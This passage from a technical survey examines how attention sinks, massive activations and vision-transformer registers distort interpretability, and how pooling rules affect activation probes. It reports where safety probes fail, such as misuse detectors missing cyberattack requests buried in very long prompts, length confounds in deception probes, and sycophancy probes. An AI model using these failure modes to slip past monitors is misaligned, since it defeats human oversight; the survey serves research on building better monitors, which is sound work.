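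The second is *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026), named after the beginning-of-sequence marker. Its method puts information into the first token by letting that token attend to everything after it, at one layer, while the model reads the prompt. Using the first-token activation at the best layer, Zhu and colleagues could identify which of 500 inputs it came from 68% of the time with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. In the unmodified models, the activation was nearly the same for every input.

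With the change, Llama-3.1-8B also averaged 60.9 on four text benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the best competing method. These results show that later tokens can use information placed in a sink, but they give no reason to look for a summary of the prompt in an ordinary model's first token.

Unlike the first token, a full stop with a very large activation can carry information from the text before it. Its smaller coordinates may hold much of that information, but normalisation shrinks them before they reach the next block. A probe on the raw activation could then recover information that has little effect on later layers. High-norm patches in vision transformers, covered in a later section, differ from both cases because attention there runs in both directions.

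### What sinks do to attention maps

An attention map shows how a head distributes its weight, but the head's output also depends on the value vectors. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) measured attention weights and value lengths in a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. At layer 1, the start marker received 78.0% of the attention and the language tokens 11.2%. The marker's value vector had length 0.73, compared with a median of 6.19 for the language tokens. Multiplying weight by length gives about 0.57 for the marker and 0.69 for the language tokens. This comparison is rough because the language tokens' values may partly cancel, but it shows how a token can receive seven times the attention without contributing more to the output.

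Hiding the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to one can also mislead. If a dormant head puts 99% of its weight on the first token, rescaling multiplies the other weights by 100. Small, possibly meaningless differences between them then look like a clear pattern. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector, without rescaling, avoids this.

### What they do to averages, similarities and principal components

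Suppose a text has 100 tokens, of which 99 have activations of length 10 and one, the sink, has an activation of length 1,000. Taking the mean divides each activation by 100, so the sink contributes a vector of length 10. This is more than the other 99 tokens contribute combined, which is at most 9.9 even if their activations all point in the same direction.

Ordinary activations do not all point the same way, so the sink's actual share is usually larger. If the 99 were mutually perpendicular, together they would contribute a vector of length

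$$\frac{10\sqrt{99}}{100} \approx 1$$

which is a tenth of the sink's contribution. Now take a second text with the same sink but completely unrelated content, perpendicular to that of the first. The cosine similarity of the two means would be about 0.99, and a researcher might conclude that the model represents the texts almost identically.

A linear probe on mean activations is less affected if all the texts have the same length, because the sink then adds the same vector to every mean and the probe's constant term can offset it. But the sink's contribution to the mean is divided by the number of tokens, so a sink activation with a norm of 1,000 contributes a vector of norm 10 in a 100-token text and norm 1 in a 1,000-token text. If lies in the training data tend to be longer than honest answers, a probe on the means can separate them by length alone.

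The sink also distorts the average length of the activations. In the example, 99 of the 100 activations have length 10, so the median is 10, but the average is 19.9. A steering vector scaled to match the average would be about twice as strong as intended.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which activations vary most, and a single sink can determine the first one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix whose rows are a text's activations:

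$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

Here $M$ is the squared length of the first token's activation, $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the other tokens' activations, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely those activations align with the first token's. In the example, $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900. Even with $\alpha = 0$, one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length. Subtracting the mean first, as PCA usually does, makes almost no difference.

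Much of the mid-depth dip in variety that Skean and colleagues measured comes from one token, so the dip is weak evidence that middle layers discard detail about the other tokens. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.02 bits in the affected layers, meaning the activations lay almost entirely along one direction. When they removed the massive activation, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits.

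The effect is also largest in the middle layers, which researchers study most often. The spike lasts from layer 2 to layer 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and from layer 7 to the last two of 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. Researchers are commonly advised to use a middle layer, which will nearly always fall inside this range. Comparing a middle layer with the first or last one may mostly detect the spike.

### Removing the distortion

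The simplest remedy is to keep the first token in the model's input but exclude it from the calculation. Two others are to scale every activation to length 1 before averaging, and to set the spiking coordinates to zero for all tokens. The table shows the result of each remedy for the example above. In the last row, the sink has an assumed length of 10 without its spike.

| Remedy | Sink's contribution to the mean | Greatest possible contribution of the others | What it can lose or miss |
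|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.9 | |
| Exclude the first token | 0 | 10 | The first word, if there is no start marker; misses later sinks |
| Scale each activation to length 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Differences in length; most of the content of a spiking delimiter |
| Set spiking coordinates to zero | 0.1 | 9.9 | Anything ordinary tokens store in those coordinates |

Excluding a start marker loses nothing about the prompt, so there is little reason to keep it. Later sinks are harder to exclude because the researcher first has to find them. A common rule, which Yoo and colleagues adopt, flags an activation if its largest coordinate is above 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median size of all coordinates in that layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this typically flagged one token per layer. Another rule compares a fixed set of coordinates with the overall size of each activation. It flagged most tokens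 in the deeper layers, including image tokens showing a helicopter that the question was about, so excluding everything it flagged would have removed the content under study.

Even a good rule for excluding tokens with very large activations may remove a full stop that holds a summary of the sentence before it. If excluding the flagged delimiters changes the result, a researcher can examine them separately before deciding whether the difference comes from the information they hold or the size of their activations.

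Scaling each activation to length 1 doesn't require a list of sinks, and it resembles the normalization the model applies before each block. But it gives every token equal weight, including those whose activations are short because they contain little information. It also leaves the sink's direction in the mean. If the other 99 activations were mutually perpendicular, the sink's contribution to the mean would still be about a tenth as long as their combined contribution.

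Setting only the coordinates with very large activations to zero preserves the rest of a delimiter token's activation vector, which is useful when summary tokens matter. These coordinates differ between models, so researchers have to identify them for each model. They also may not account for the whole attention sink. When Ran-Milo and colleagues disabled three such coordinates in the keys of GPT-2, the first token kept 65% of its usual attention.

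All three corrections leave the model unchanged. Similar changes inside the model affect its behaviour, though not always for the worse. Shi and colleagues masked some of the attention-input coordinates that normalisation amplifies most, which weakened the sinks without eliminating them. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the MMLU exam rose from 53.8% to 54.3%. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections, after which attention to the first token is close to zero from layer 5 onwards. The attention maps are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model. An audit of the original model that relied on them would have to show that the same heads have the same functions there.

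## Registers and class tokens in vision models

Unlike most language models, vision transformers usually have no causal mask, so any token can gather information from the whole image. Some tokens for empty background patches do gather it, so a probe on a patch of sky may identify an aircraft elsewhere in the image.

### Patches and the class token

A vision transformer cuts an image into equal square patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called a patch token. It adds a second vector to each token to encode the patch's position. In the name ViT-L/14, "L" stands for the large size and 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. With patches of that width, an image of 518 × 518 pixels becomes 37 × 37, or 1,369, patch tokens.

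Most vision transformers have a class token in addition to the patch tokens. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, so it holds nothing about the image until attention brings in information from the patches. Its final activation serves as the model's summary of the whole image. Researchers often plot the class token's last-layer attention to each patch as a heat map and interpret the bright patches as the ones the model relied on.

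Most of the evidence comes from a few model families. DINOv2, from Meta, learns from images without labels. CLIP and its open reproduction OpenCLIP learn to match images with captions, and DeiT-III learns from labelled images.

### Background patches that describe the whole image

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, investigated bright spots in empty parts of DINOv2's attention maps. In the largest DINOv2 model, the output activations at these patches had norms, or lengths, above 150, while most others were between 0 and 100. About 2.4% of patches had norms above 150. These high-norm patches tended to look like their neighbours, as patches of plain sky do, and were more common near the borders of the image.

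The researchers used linear probes to find out what information these high-norm patches held. They tested for local information by predicting each patch's position and pixels. They tested for global information by training a classifier to identify each image's category from the activation of a single patch, picked at random from that image.

| Test | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
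|---|---|---|---|
| Position predicted correctly | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| Average distance from true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | |
| Error in reconstructing pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
| Category, ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Category, aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Category, car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Category, bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

The high-norm patches had lost much of their local information and gained a great deal of information about the whole image. Classifying an image from one of them was far more accurate than from an ordinary patch for aircraft, cars and birds, but only about 3 points more accurate on ImageNet. Ordinary patches also carry some information about the whole image, since one was enough to identify the right ImageNet category two times in three.

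The high norms emerged around layer 15 of the 40-layer model. They appeared only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse them to store and process global information.

### Adding registers

To fix this, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, where the model could put this information instead. Registers have learned starting values, contain no part of the image and are discarded at the output. The unusually high norms then appeared in the registers instead of the patches.

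The registers also held much of the information otherwise found in high-norm patches. On the aircraft images, a classifier scored 73.3% using a high-norm patch from a model without registers, and 71.1% using the register from a model with one register. Ordinary patches hardly changed. A probe predicted their positions with 66.3% accuracy in the model without registers and 65.8% in the model with four.

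One register was enough to remove the visible spots. Registers also changed the success rate of a method that finds objects by comparing patch features. On one set of photographs, the rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP. For OpenCLIP, the method used the value vectors from attention, and the spots were visible only in the queries and keys. Whether a high-norm patch distorts a result can therefore depend on which component the researcher reads.

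### How a background patch comes to hold global information

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced the process through DINOv2-L using 100 images. They picked out "rogue" patches, defined as background patches that received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any patch showing an object. The events happened in this order:

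1. In blocks 13 to 15, the rogue patches attended strongly to the class token, with an attention weight that reached 0.40.
2. Around block 17, their norms rose sharply.
3. Around blocks 18 to 20, the class token began to attend heavily to them.

The order suggests that the patches copy global information from the class token before their norms rise. To test this, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention any patch could give the class token, at every layer, and redistributed the excess among the other tokens. If $\alpha_{iC}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives the class token and $\Omega$ is the cap, the new weights are

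$$\tilde{\alpha}_{iC} = \min(\alpha_{iC}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{1-\tilde{\alpha}_{iC}}{1-\alpha_{iC}} \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

They left the class token's own attention weights alone.

| Cap | Norm of rogue patches | Norm of other background patches | Class token's attention to rogue patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
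| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

The steady fall is good evidence that reading the class token helps cause the high norms. Even when the rogue patches could not read it at all, their norms were still about 2.5 times those of other background patches, so it isn't the only cause. The average norm for the rest of the background also fell, so the high norms did not simply move to other patches.

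Ma and colleagues also analysed a simplified transformer with attention and residual connections but no MLPs or normalisation. If every patch gives the class token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ at each layer, the largest relative distance between a patch and the class token is multiplied by at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ per layer, so with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it falls by at least a fifth. This explains how patches could come to resemble the class token, but not why only some do or why their norms grow so much.

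*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in patch norms largely to a few neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the largest patch norms jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and strong attention from the class token followed. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at high-norm patches.

These neurons control where the high norms appear. When Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the high norm moved to that patch. They also added an extra token that started as all zeros and moved the high norms there, which gave the model a register without any training.

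In DINOv2-L, a classifier using this untrained register scored 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as one using a high-norm patch and well above the 73.3% for a patch at the centre of the image. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 depends on the large activations, but they can be in the register instead of the image patches. Moving them there left accuracy at 71.3%, whereas setting the neurons to zero without moving the activations lowered performance by about 20%.

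Moving the high norms also shows how much local information a patch can lose. CLIP can misclassify an object when someone writes the name of another object on it. These attacks worked 50.5% of the time, but 7.5% of the time after Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches that contained the writing. Covering the text with its average colour lowered the success rate by about the same amount.

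High-norm patches resemble attention sinks in language models in that a few MLP neurons produce very large activations, which then attract attention. But a high-norm patch can identify the subject of the image, while a language model's first token cannot contain anything about later text. High-norm patches also vary in position from image to image, unlike the first token. A full stop that is both a sink and a summary token is a closer match to a high-norm patch.

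### Which models have high-norm patches

Model size is a poor predictor of whether a vision transformer has high-norm patches. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the original tests on more models and found these patches in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, but not in the original DINO or in the small and base versions of DINOv2. In OpenCLIP-B and a medium-sized DeiT-III, a classifier that read the highest-norm patches scored about 10 points higher than one that read ordinary patches. In DINOv2-S, the difference was only 1.4 points.

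The pattern also changed in Swin and PVT, which process images at several resolutions and have no class token. In PVT-b2, a probe on the highest-norm tokens predicted their positions perfectly, while a classifier scored 63.5% with them and 69.3% with ordinary tokens. The probe's perfect score could simply mean that these tokens always occur in the same place. Either way, a high norm is not a reliable sign of global information in these architectures.

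Baxevanakis and colleagues also object to equating bright spots in attention maps with high-norm patches. In DINOv2-L, they found bright spots at patches whose output norms were not unusual. However, Ma and colleagues report that norms in this model drop sharply in the final block, so they measured them one block earlier, where the rogue patches had an average norm of 523. The final block computes attention from the activations that enter it, so its attention map and its output norms describe different layers. This probably explains at least part of the mismatch.

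The same problem may affect the finding that DINOv2-base has no high-norm patches. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 96.2% of the variance in patch activations at block 8 of that model. Adding registers reduced this to about 4%. The most likely explanation is that DINOv2-base also has very large patch activations partway through the network, which disappear before the output. Researchers should therefore check norms at the layer they are studying.

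Missing such a direction can make a sparse autoencoder look much better than it is. If the direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of everything else}}{\text{unexplained share of the total}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

With $w = 0.962$, the ratio is about 26. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A researcher who saw only the first figure would think the SAEs had captured nearly everything about the patches.

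### Clean attention maps can omit the main source

Registers remove the spots from attention maps, but the maps may still not show where the class token gets its information. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, split what an attention head brings to the class token into two parts:

$$o = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patches}} \alpha_i v_i \;+ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{registers}} \alpha_j v_j$$

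Here $\alpha$ is an attention weight and $v$ is a value vector. A heat map over the image shows only the weights in the first sum. In the small and base versions of DINOv2 with registers, most of the class token's attention in the last layer went to patches. In the large and giant versions, more went to registers, though in the giant version the split varied widely between images.

Attention weights alone don't show how much patches and registers each contribute, so Lappe and Giese also restricted the class token's attention in the last layer to only patches or only registers. They compared the results with the normal output across a set of photographs. In the small and base models, attention to patches alone reproduced the similarities between images almost perfectly. In the giant model it did not, and attention to registers alone came closer to the normal output than attention to patches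 alone.

For one photograph, the giant model's attention map looked clean, but the contribution from the patches was nearly perpendicular to the layer's full output (cosine similarity −0.0092). This case is extreme, but it shows how little a clean map can reveal. The information in the registers must have come from patches in earlier layers, and a map of the last layer can't show which ones.

Leaving out the registers does not fix this, because the class token can itself act as a register. The residual connection carries the class token's earlier content forward. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, that content dominated the output of the last attention block, and the class token was already close to its final form one layer earlier. In the three smaller versions, the class token changed abruptly at the last layer, which suggests that the patches still had a strong influence there.

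An attention map can outline objects more accurately while the patches contribute less to the output. Ma and colleagues outlined objects by keeping the patches with above-average attention, then measured how well these overlapped with the true objects. Adding registers raised the overlap from 0.474 to 0.614 in the giant DINOv2, the model in which Lappe and Giese found the weakest link between patches and output. In the large version, adding registers lowered the overlap from 0.552 to 0.520. An accurate outline is therefore not good evidence that a map shows what the model used.

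A register can carry information about the image even when its activations have very high cosine similarity between images. In the giant model, the register with the highest norm had an average similarity of 0.9989. A few enormous coordinates produce most of that similarity, and normalisation shrinks them before the next attention block, so the remaining coordinates can still carry information that differs between images.

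### Class tokens and patches at different layers

The class token is a poor place to look for image content in early layers. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs at every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and counted how many features were active on each token. Each patch token had about 300 to 700 active features. The class token had few at first, then many more from around layers 6 and 7. This is consistent with the class token starting out identical for every image and gradually collecting information.

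Joseph and colleagues contrast the patches with tokens in GPT-2, which had only 20 to 50 active features each. That comparison is less informative because the number of active features also depends on how strongly training penalises them. Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features that caused mistakes, such as those for written words, and found that this worked best in the middle layers.

How similar a class token appears to the patches also depends on whether the researcher reads the activations before or after normalisation. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between class and patch tokens before and after each operation in several models. The normalisation before attention brought the similarity close to zero or below, and attention then raised it again.

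Normalisation seems to separate class tokens from patch tokens in these models. When Marouani and colleagues gave the two types separate normalisation weights in DINOv2-L, the average segmentation score rose from 64.5 to 65.6, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. An SAE or probe trained on patches may therefore work badly on class tokens, even at the same layer.

### Local and global features in CLIP

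An SAE feature labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to a patch of fur. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) tried to tell these two kinds of feature apart by cropping each image twice, with the second crop shifted one patch down and one to the right. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but their grid positions and some of their surroundings differ.

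This tiny shift moved the high-norm patches. Ro and colleagues measured the change in the class token's attention using earth mover's distance, the average distance the attention would have to move to turn one map into the other. In CLIP-B/16, the distance was 5.4 grid steps for attention to high-norm patches and 2.5 for attention to the others. Whether a patch acquires a high norm therefore depends on more than its pixels.

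They then applied the same test to each SAE feature, using the five images that activated it most strongly:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{5D} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

$M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ map where feature $j$ is active in the two crops of image $m$. EMD is the earth mover's distance between these maps, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared grid. A low score means the feature stays with the same content. In CLIP-B/16, Ro and colleagues classified 17,329 features as local and 7,247 as global.

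The global features were active almost entirely on high-norm patches, with an average activation of 83.5 there and 1.7 elsewhere. The local features averaged 10.4 on high-norm patches and 31.5 elsewhere. But in CLIP-L/14-336px, the local features were more active on high-norm patches than elsewhere, so a high norm does not rule out local features.

Removing the local features from CLIP-B/16's patches reduced the score for labelling regions from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global features left it almost unchanged at 26.0. This is strong evidence that the local features hold local detail. The evidence that the global features describe the whole image is weaker, because any feature tied to high-norm patches will move when those patches do, whatever it represents. Better support comes from CLIP-L/14-336px, where removing the local features raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so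 what remained was enough to classify images.

### Separate sparse autoencoders for registers and high-norm patches

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) directly compared registers with high-norm patches in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They collected activations from layer 8 of DINOv2-small, with and without registers, and trained separate SAEs on the registers, on the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, and on all tokens together. For each feature, they had Gemma 3, a Google model that reads images, describe the nine patches where the feature was most active.

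Register features mostly corresponded to high-level concepts, while features from high-norm patches corresponded to background, structure and texture. Varma and colleagues propose that high-norm patches are a "texture sink". This seems to contradict the earlier finding that such patches hold global information, but there are two reasons to doubt the contradiction.

One concern is the choice of model. Selecting the top 2.37% of patches by norm always yields some patches, even if none has an unusual norm, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no clear outliers in the output of DINOv2-small. Another concern is the labelling method. High-norm patches tend to be in the background, so a description of their pixels will mention background and texture even if their activations represent an object elsewhere in the image. Varma and colleagues also compared the activations with CLIP's concepts and got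 similar results, which slightly reduces this second concern, but a classifier trained on the same patches would be a better test.

They also tested how much the model depends on these features. Setting the five most active register features to zero reduced the similarity to the model's original representation by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the features from high-norm patches. But setting the five least active register features to zero reduced the similarity by 47.05%, so the damage hardly depended on what the features represented. Some of the damage may come from the SAE, whose reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original activations.

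A simpler test, without the SAE, replaced registers with their average activations. Replacing one of the four registers reduced the similarity by about 0.01, but replacing two reduced it by about 0.50. The model evidently needs most of its registers, but this doesn't establish that they hold the high-level concepts in the labels.

### What a feature on a patch can mean

Suppose an SAE feature is active on a patch of empty sky in a photograph of a fighter jet. If the patch has a high norm, the feature may describe the jet rather than the sky. A researcher who looks only at the pixels of the patches where such a feature is most active will mislabel it. It would help to show the whole image beside each patch, check the patch's norm at the SAE's layer, and shift the image by one patch to see whether the feature stays with the same piece of sky.

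An attention map of the same photograph could mislead in two ways. Without registers, a bright spot in the sky suggests that the model relied on the sky, when that patch may be supplying information about the jet. With registers, the map may outline the jet even though most of the class token's information comes from registers, which the map leaves out. The second error is harder to notice because the map looks plausible. Anyone who publishes such a map should also report how much attention went to the registers and whether attention to the patches alone reproduces the model's output.

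These errors can carry over into language models that take images as input. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, Jiang and colleagues found that high-norm patches from the image encoder created false bright spots in the language model's attention to the picture. Adding an untrained register to the encoder removed the spots and left the average score on eight benchmarks at 46.2. The attention map for one question about "the man closest to us" then showed that the model had located the wrong man.

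## Averaging or selecting across tokens and layers

Averaging over a reply weakens the evidence of a lie if the lie takes up only one word, but strengthens it if the lie takes up the whole reply. Researchers often don't know in advance how widely the evidence is spread, so their choice of pooling rule is partly a guess.

### The rules

Let $h_t$ be the activation at position $t$ of a text with $n$ tokens, all at one layer. A linear probe with direction $v$ gives each token a score $s_t = v \cdot h_t$. These are the common ways to turn the scores into a single score for the text:

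| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $\alpha_t = \exp(q \cdot h_t) / \sum_u \exp(q \cdot h_u)$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} s_{t-i}$ |
| MultiMax | $\sum_{j=1}^{H} \max_t\, v_j \cdot y_t$ |

Attention pooling trains the vector $q$ together with $v$, so the probe learns how much weight to give each token. A variant called softmax pooling computes the weights from the scores themselves, so it has no extra parameters to learn. The rolling rule averages the scores in each window of $w$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

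Google DeepMind developed MultiMax in its work on misuse detectors (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A small neural network first turns each activation $h_t$ into a shorter vector $y_t$. Each of $H$ heads then picks the token that scores highest along its own direction $v_j$, so different heads can pick different tokens.

"Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, as in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). The resulting vector may combine coordinates from dozens of tokens and resemble none of them, and its largest values can come from an attention sink.

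### What averaging costs and saves

Suppose a rule covers $w$ tokens. The evidence adds $\delta$ to the scores of $k$ of them, and every score also contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean dilutes the signal to $k\delta/w$, but it also reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\frac{k\delta/w}{\sigma/\sqrt{w}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{w}}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

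Averaging over a 100-token reply makes the signal ten times clearer than it is at any one token if it is present at all 100, but ten times fainter if it is present at only one. The two effects cancel when the number of tokens carrying the signal, $k$, is the square root of the number averaged, $w$. This is 10 tokens in 100 or about 32 in 1,000.

The maximum keeps a brief signal at full strength, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a probability $p$ of crossing the threshold, a harmless text of $n$ tokens sets off the alarm with probability

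$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a false-positive rate of $p = 0.1\%$ per token and $n = 1{,}000$ independent tokens, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63%. To keep the rate for the whole text at 0.1%, the rate per token has to be about one in a million. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 3.1 to 4.75 standard deviations, or to 6.0 for a text of a million tokens. These are modest increases, but they grow quickly if extreme scores are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

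The next table compares the two rules on a 1,000-token text under these assumptions. It gives the signal strength per token, in standard deviations, at which each rule detects half the positive texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the negative ones.

| Tokens with the signal | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

A rolling window is useful when the signal spans several tokens but not the whole sequence. If the ten tokens in the second row are consecutive, averaging over a window of ten can detect a signal of 1.5 standard deviations per token, which is less than half of what taking the maximum requires. If the signal is at a single token, it must be about 15 standard deviations for the same window to detect it.

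In real text, noise is correlated across tokens. If the noise at any two tokens has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean noise over $w$ tokens is $\sigma^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/w)$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, averaging 1,000 tokens reduces the noise only to $0.32\sigma$, compared with $0.03\sigma$ for independent noise. A formal style or an unusual topic can shift the score of every token in the same direction, and averaging within that text does not remove the shift. Correlation also makes the 63% figure too high, because false alarms then tend to cluster in the same texts.

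### Which rule suits which concept

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compare these rules most directly in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on synthetic messages to detect conversations in which a model's words could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and were tested on six other datasets.

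Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, with only small differences between them. Using only the last token worked poorly throughout. Taking the maximum over single tokens or over 40-token rolling means worked nearly as well as the best methods on medical text, where a few specific words may reveal the stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the ranking to the fact that the best three rules take every token into account. The last token's activation can also draw on the whole conversation through the model's attention, so its poor result suggests that the model doesn't carry a full assessment of the stakes to the end of the text, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

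Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also found that mean-pooled and attention probes did better than last-token probes on high-stakes conversations, but they found the opposite for sycophancy. They used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fitted each probe's direction both by logistic regression and as the difference between the two classes' average activations. On new high-stakes conversations, the two mean-pooled probes had AUROCs of 0.774 and 0.737 and the attention probe 0.755, compared with 0.687 and 0.686 for the last-token probes.

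In the sycophancy data, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the model either agrees or corrects it. The replies follow a template of about a dozen tokens and differ only in the final word or so. A last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on new examples about arithmetic, while the two mean-pooled probes did worst. The attention probe scored close to the last-token probes. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's error.

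This result mostly reflects how the dataset was built. If a model flattered a user over several paragraphs, the evidence would be spread across more tokens, and the mean might do well. Bajwa and Poesio also did not check whether the probes can distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement, which repeats the user's words too.

In their work on high-stakes messages, Bajwa and Poesio left out chat-template markers before pooling to avoid diluting the signal. The markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes. In other tasks they may hold the information of interest, so leaving them out is a choice to test and report.

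### Inputs much longer than the training data

Whether averaging or selecting works better depends partly on the length of the text, even if the concept stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by surrounding a request with software code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

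| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then the maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean probe failed, as expected, because a short request barely affects an average over a million tokens. Averaging is probably less harmful than this probe's score suggests, though, because the probe lacked the small neural network that the others had, and Kramár and colleagues report that their training settings suited larger probes. On ordinary datasets without a change in length, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for standard logistic regression.

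The two attention probes trained only on short prompts make a fairer comparison. Applying attention within short windows and then taking the maximum cut the share of missed attacks from 88% to 3%. Ordinary attention pooling fails here because its weights must sum to one over the whole prompt. A token whose attention score is 9.2 higher than every other token's gets 99% of the weight among 100 tokens, but only about 1% among a million. Kramár and colleagues say at one point that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but in this test the ordinary attention probe raised none and missed most of the attacks.

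MultiMax has the opposite weakness. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of short harmless prompts and 7.76% of long ones. The version with 20 heads did far worse, probably because each head adds another chance of an extreme score. Kramár and colleagues set all thresholds on short prompts, so a separate, higher threshold for long prompts would remove some of these false alarms but cause more missed attacks.

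Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. When prompt length did not change between training and testing, the rules performed almost equally well. On a collection of standard classification tasks with Gemma-2 9B, attention had a median AUROC of 0.983 and MultiMax 0.979. Comparing the rules on such tasks would not show how they perform at a million tokens.

A detector that watches a reply while the model is writing it can't wait for the average over the whole reply. For this purpose, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained probes at Anthropic on averages over a sliding window of $M$ tokens:

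$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Here $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$. A single token with an unusually high score adds only $1/M$ of that score to the average, so the probe has to detect harm over several tokens in a row.

Labels that describe whole exchanges cause a further difficulty. A harmful exchange usually begins with harmless tokens, and a probe trained to flag every token would learn to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the training towards the tokens that indicate harm most strongly, so the probe can classify the opening as harmless and change its classification later.

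### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known probe for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). According to Bajwa and Poesio, the probe reads layer 22 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scores every token of a reply and averages the scores.

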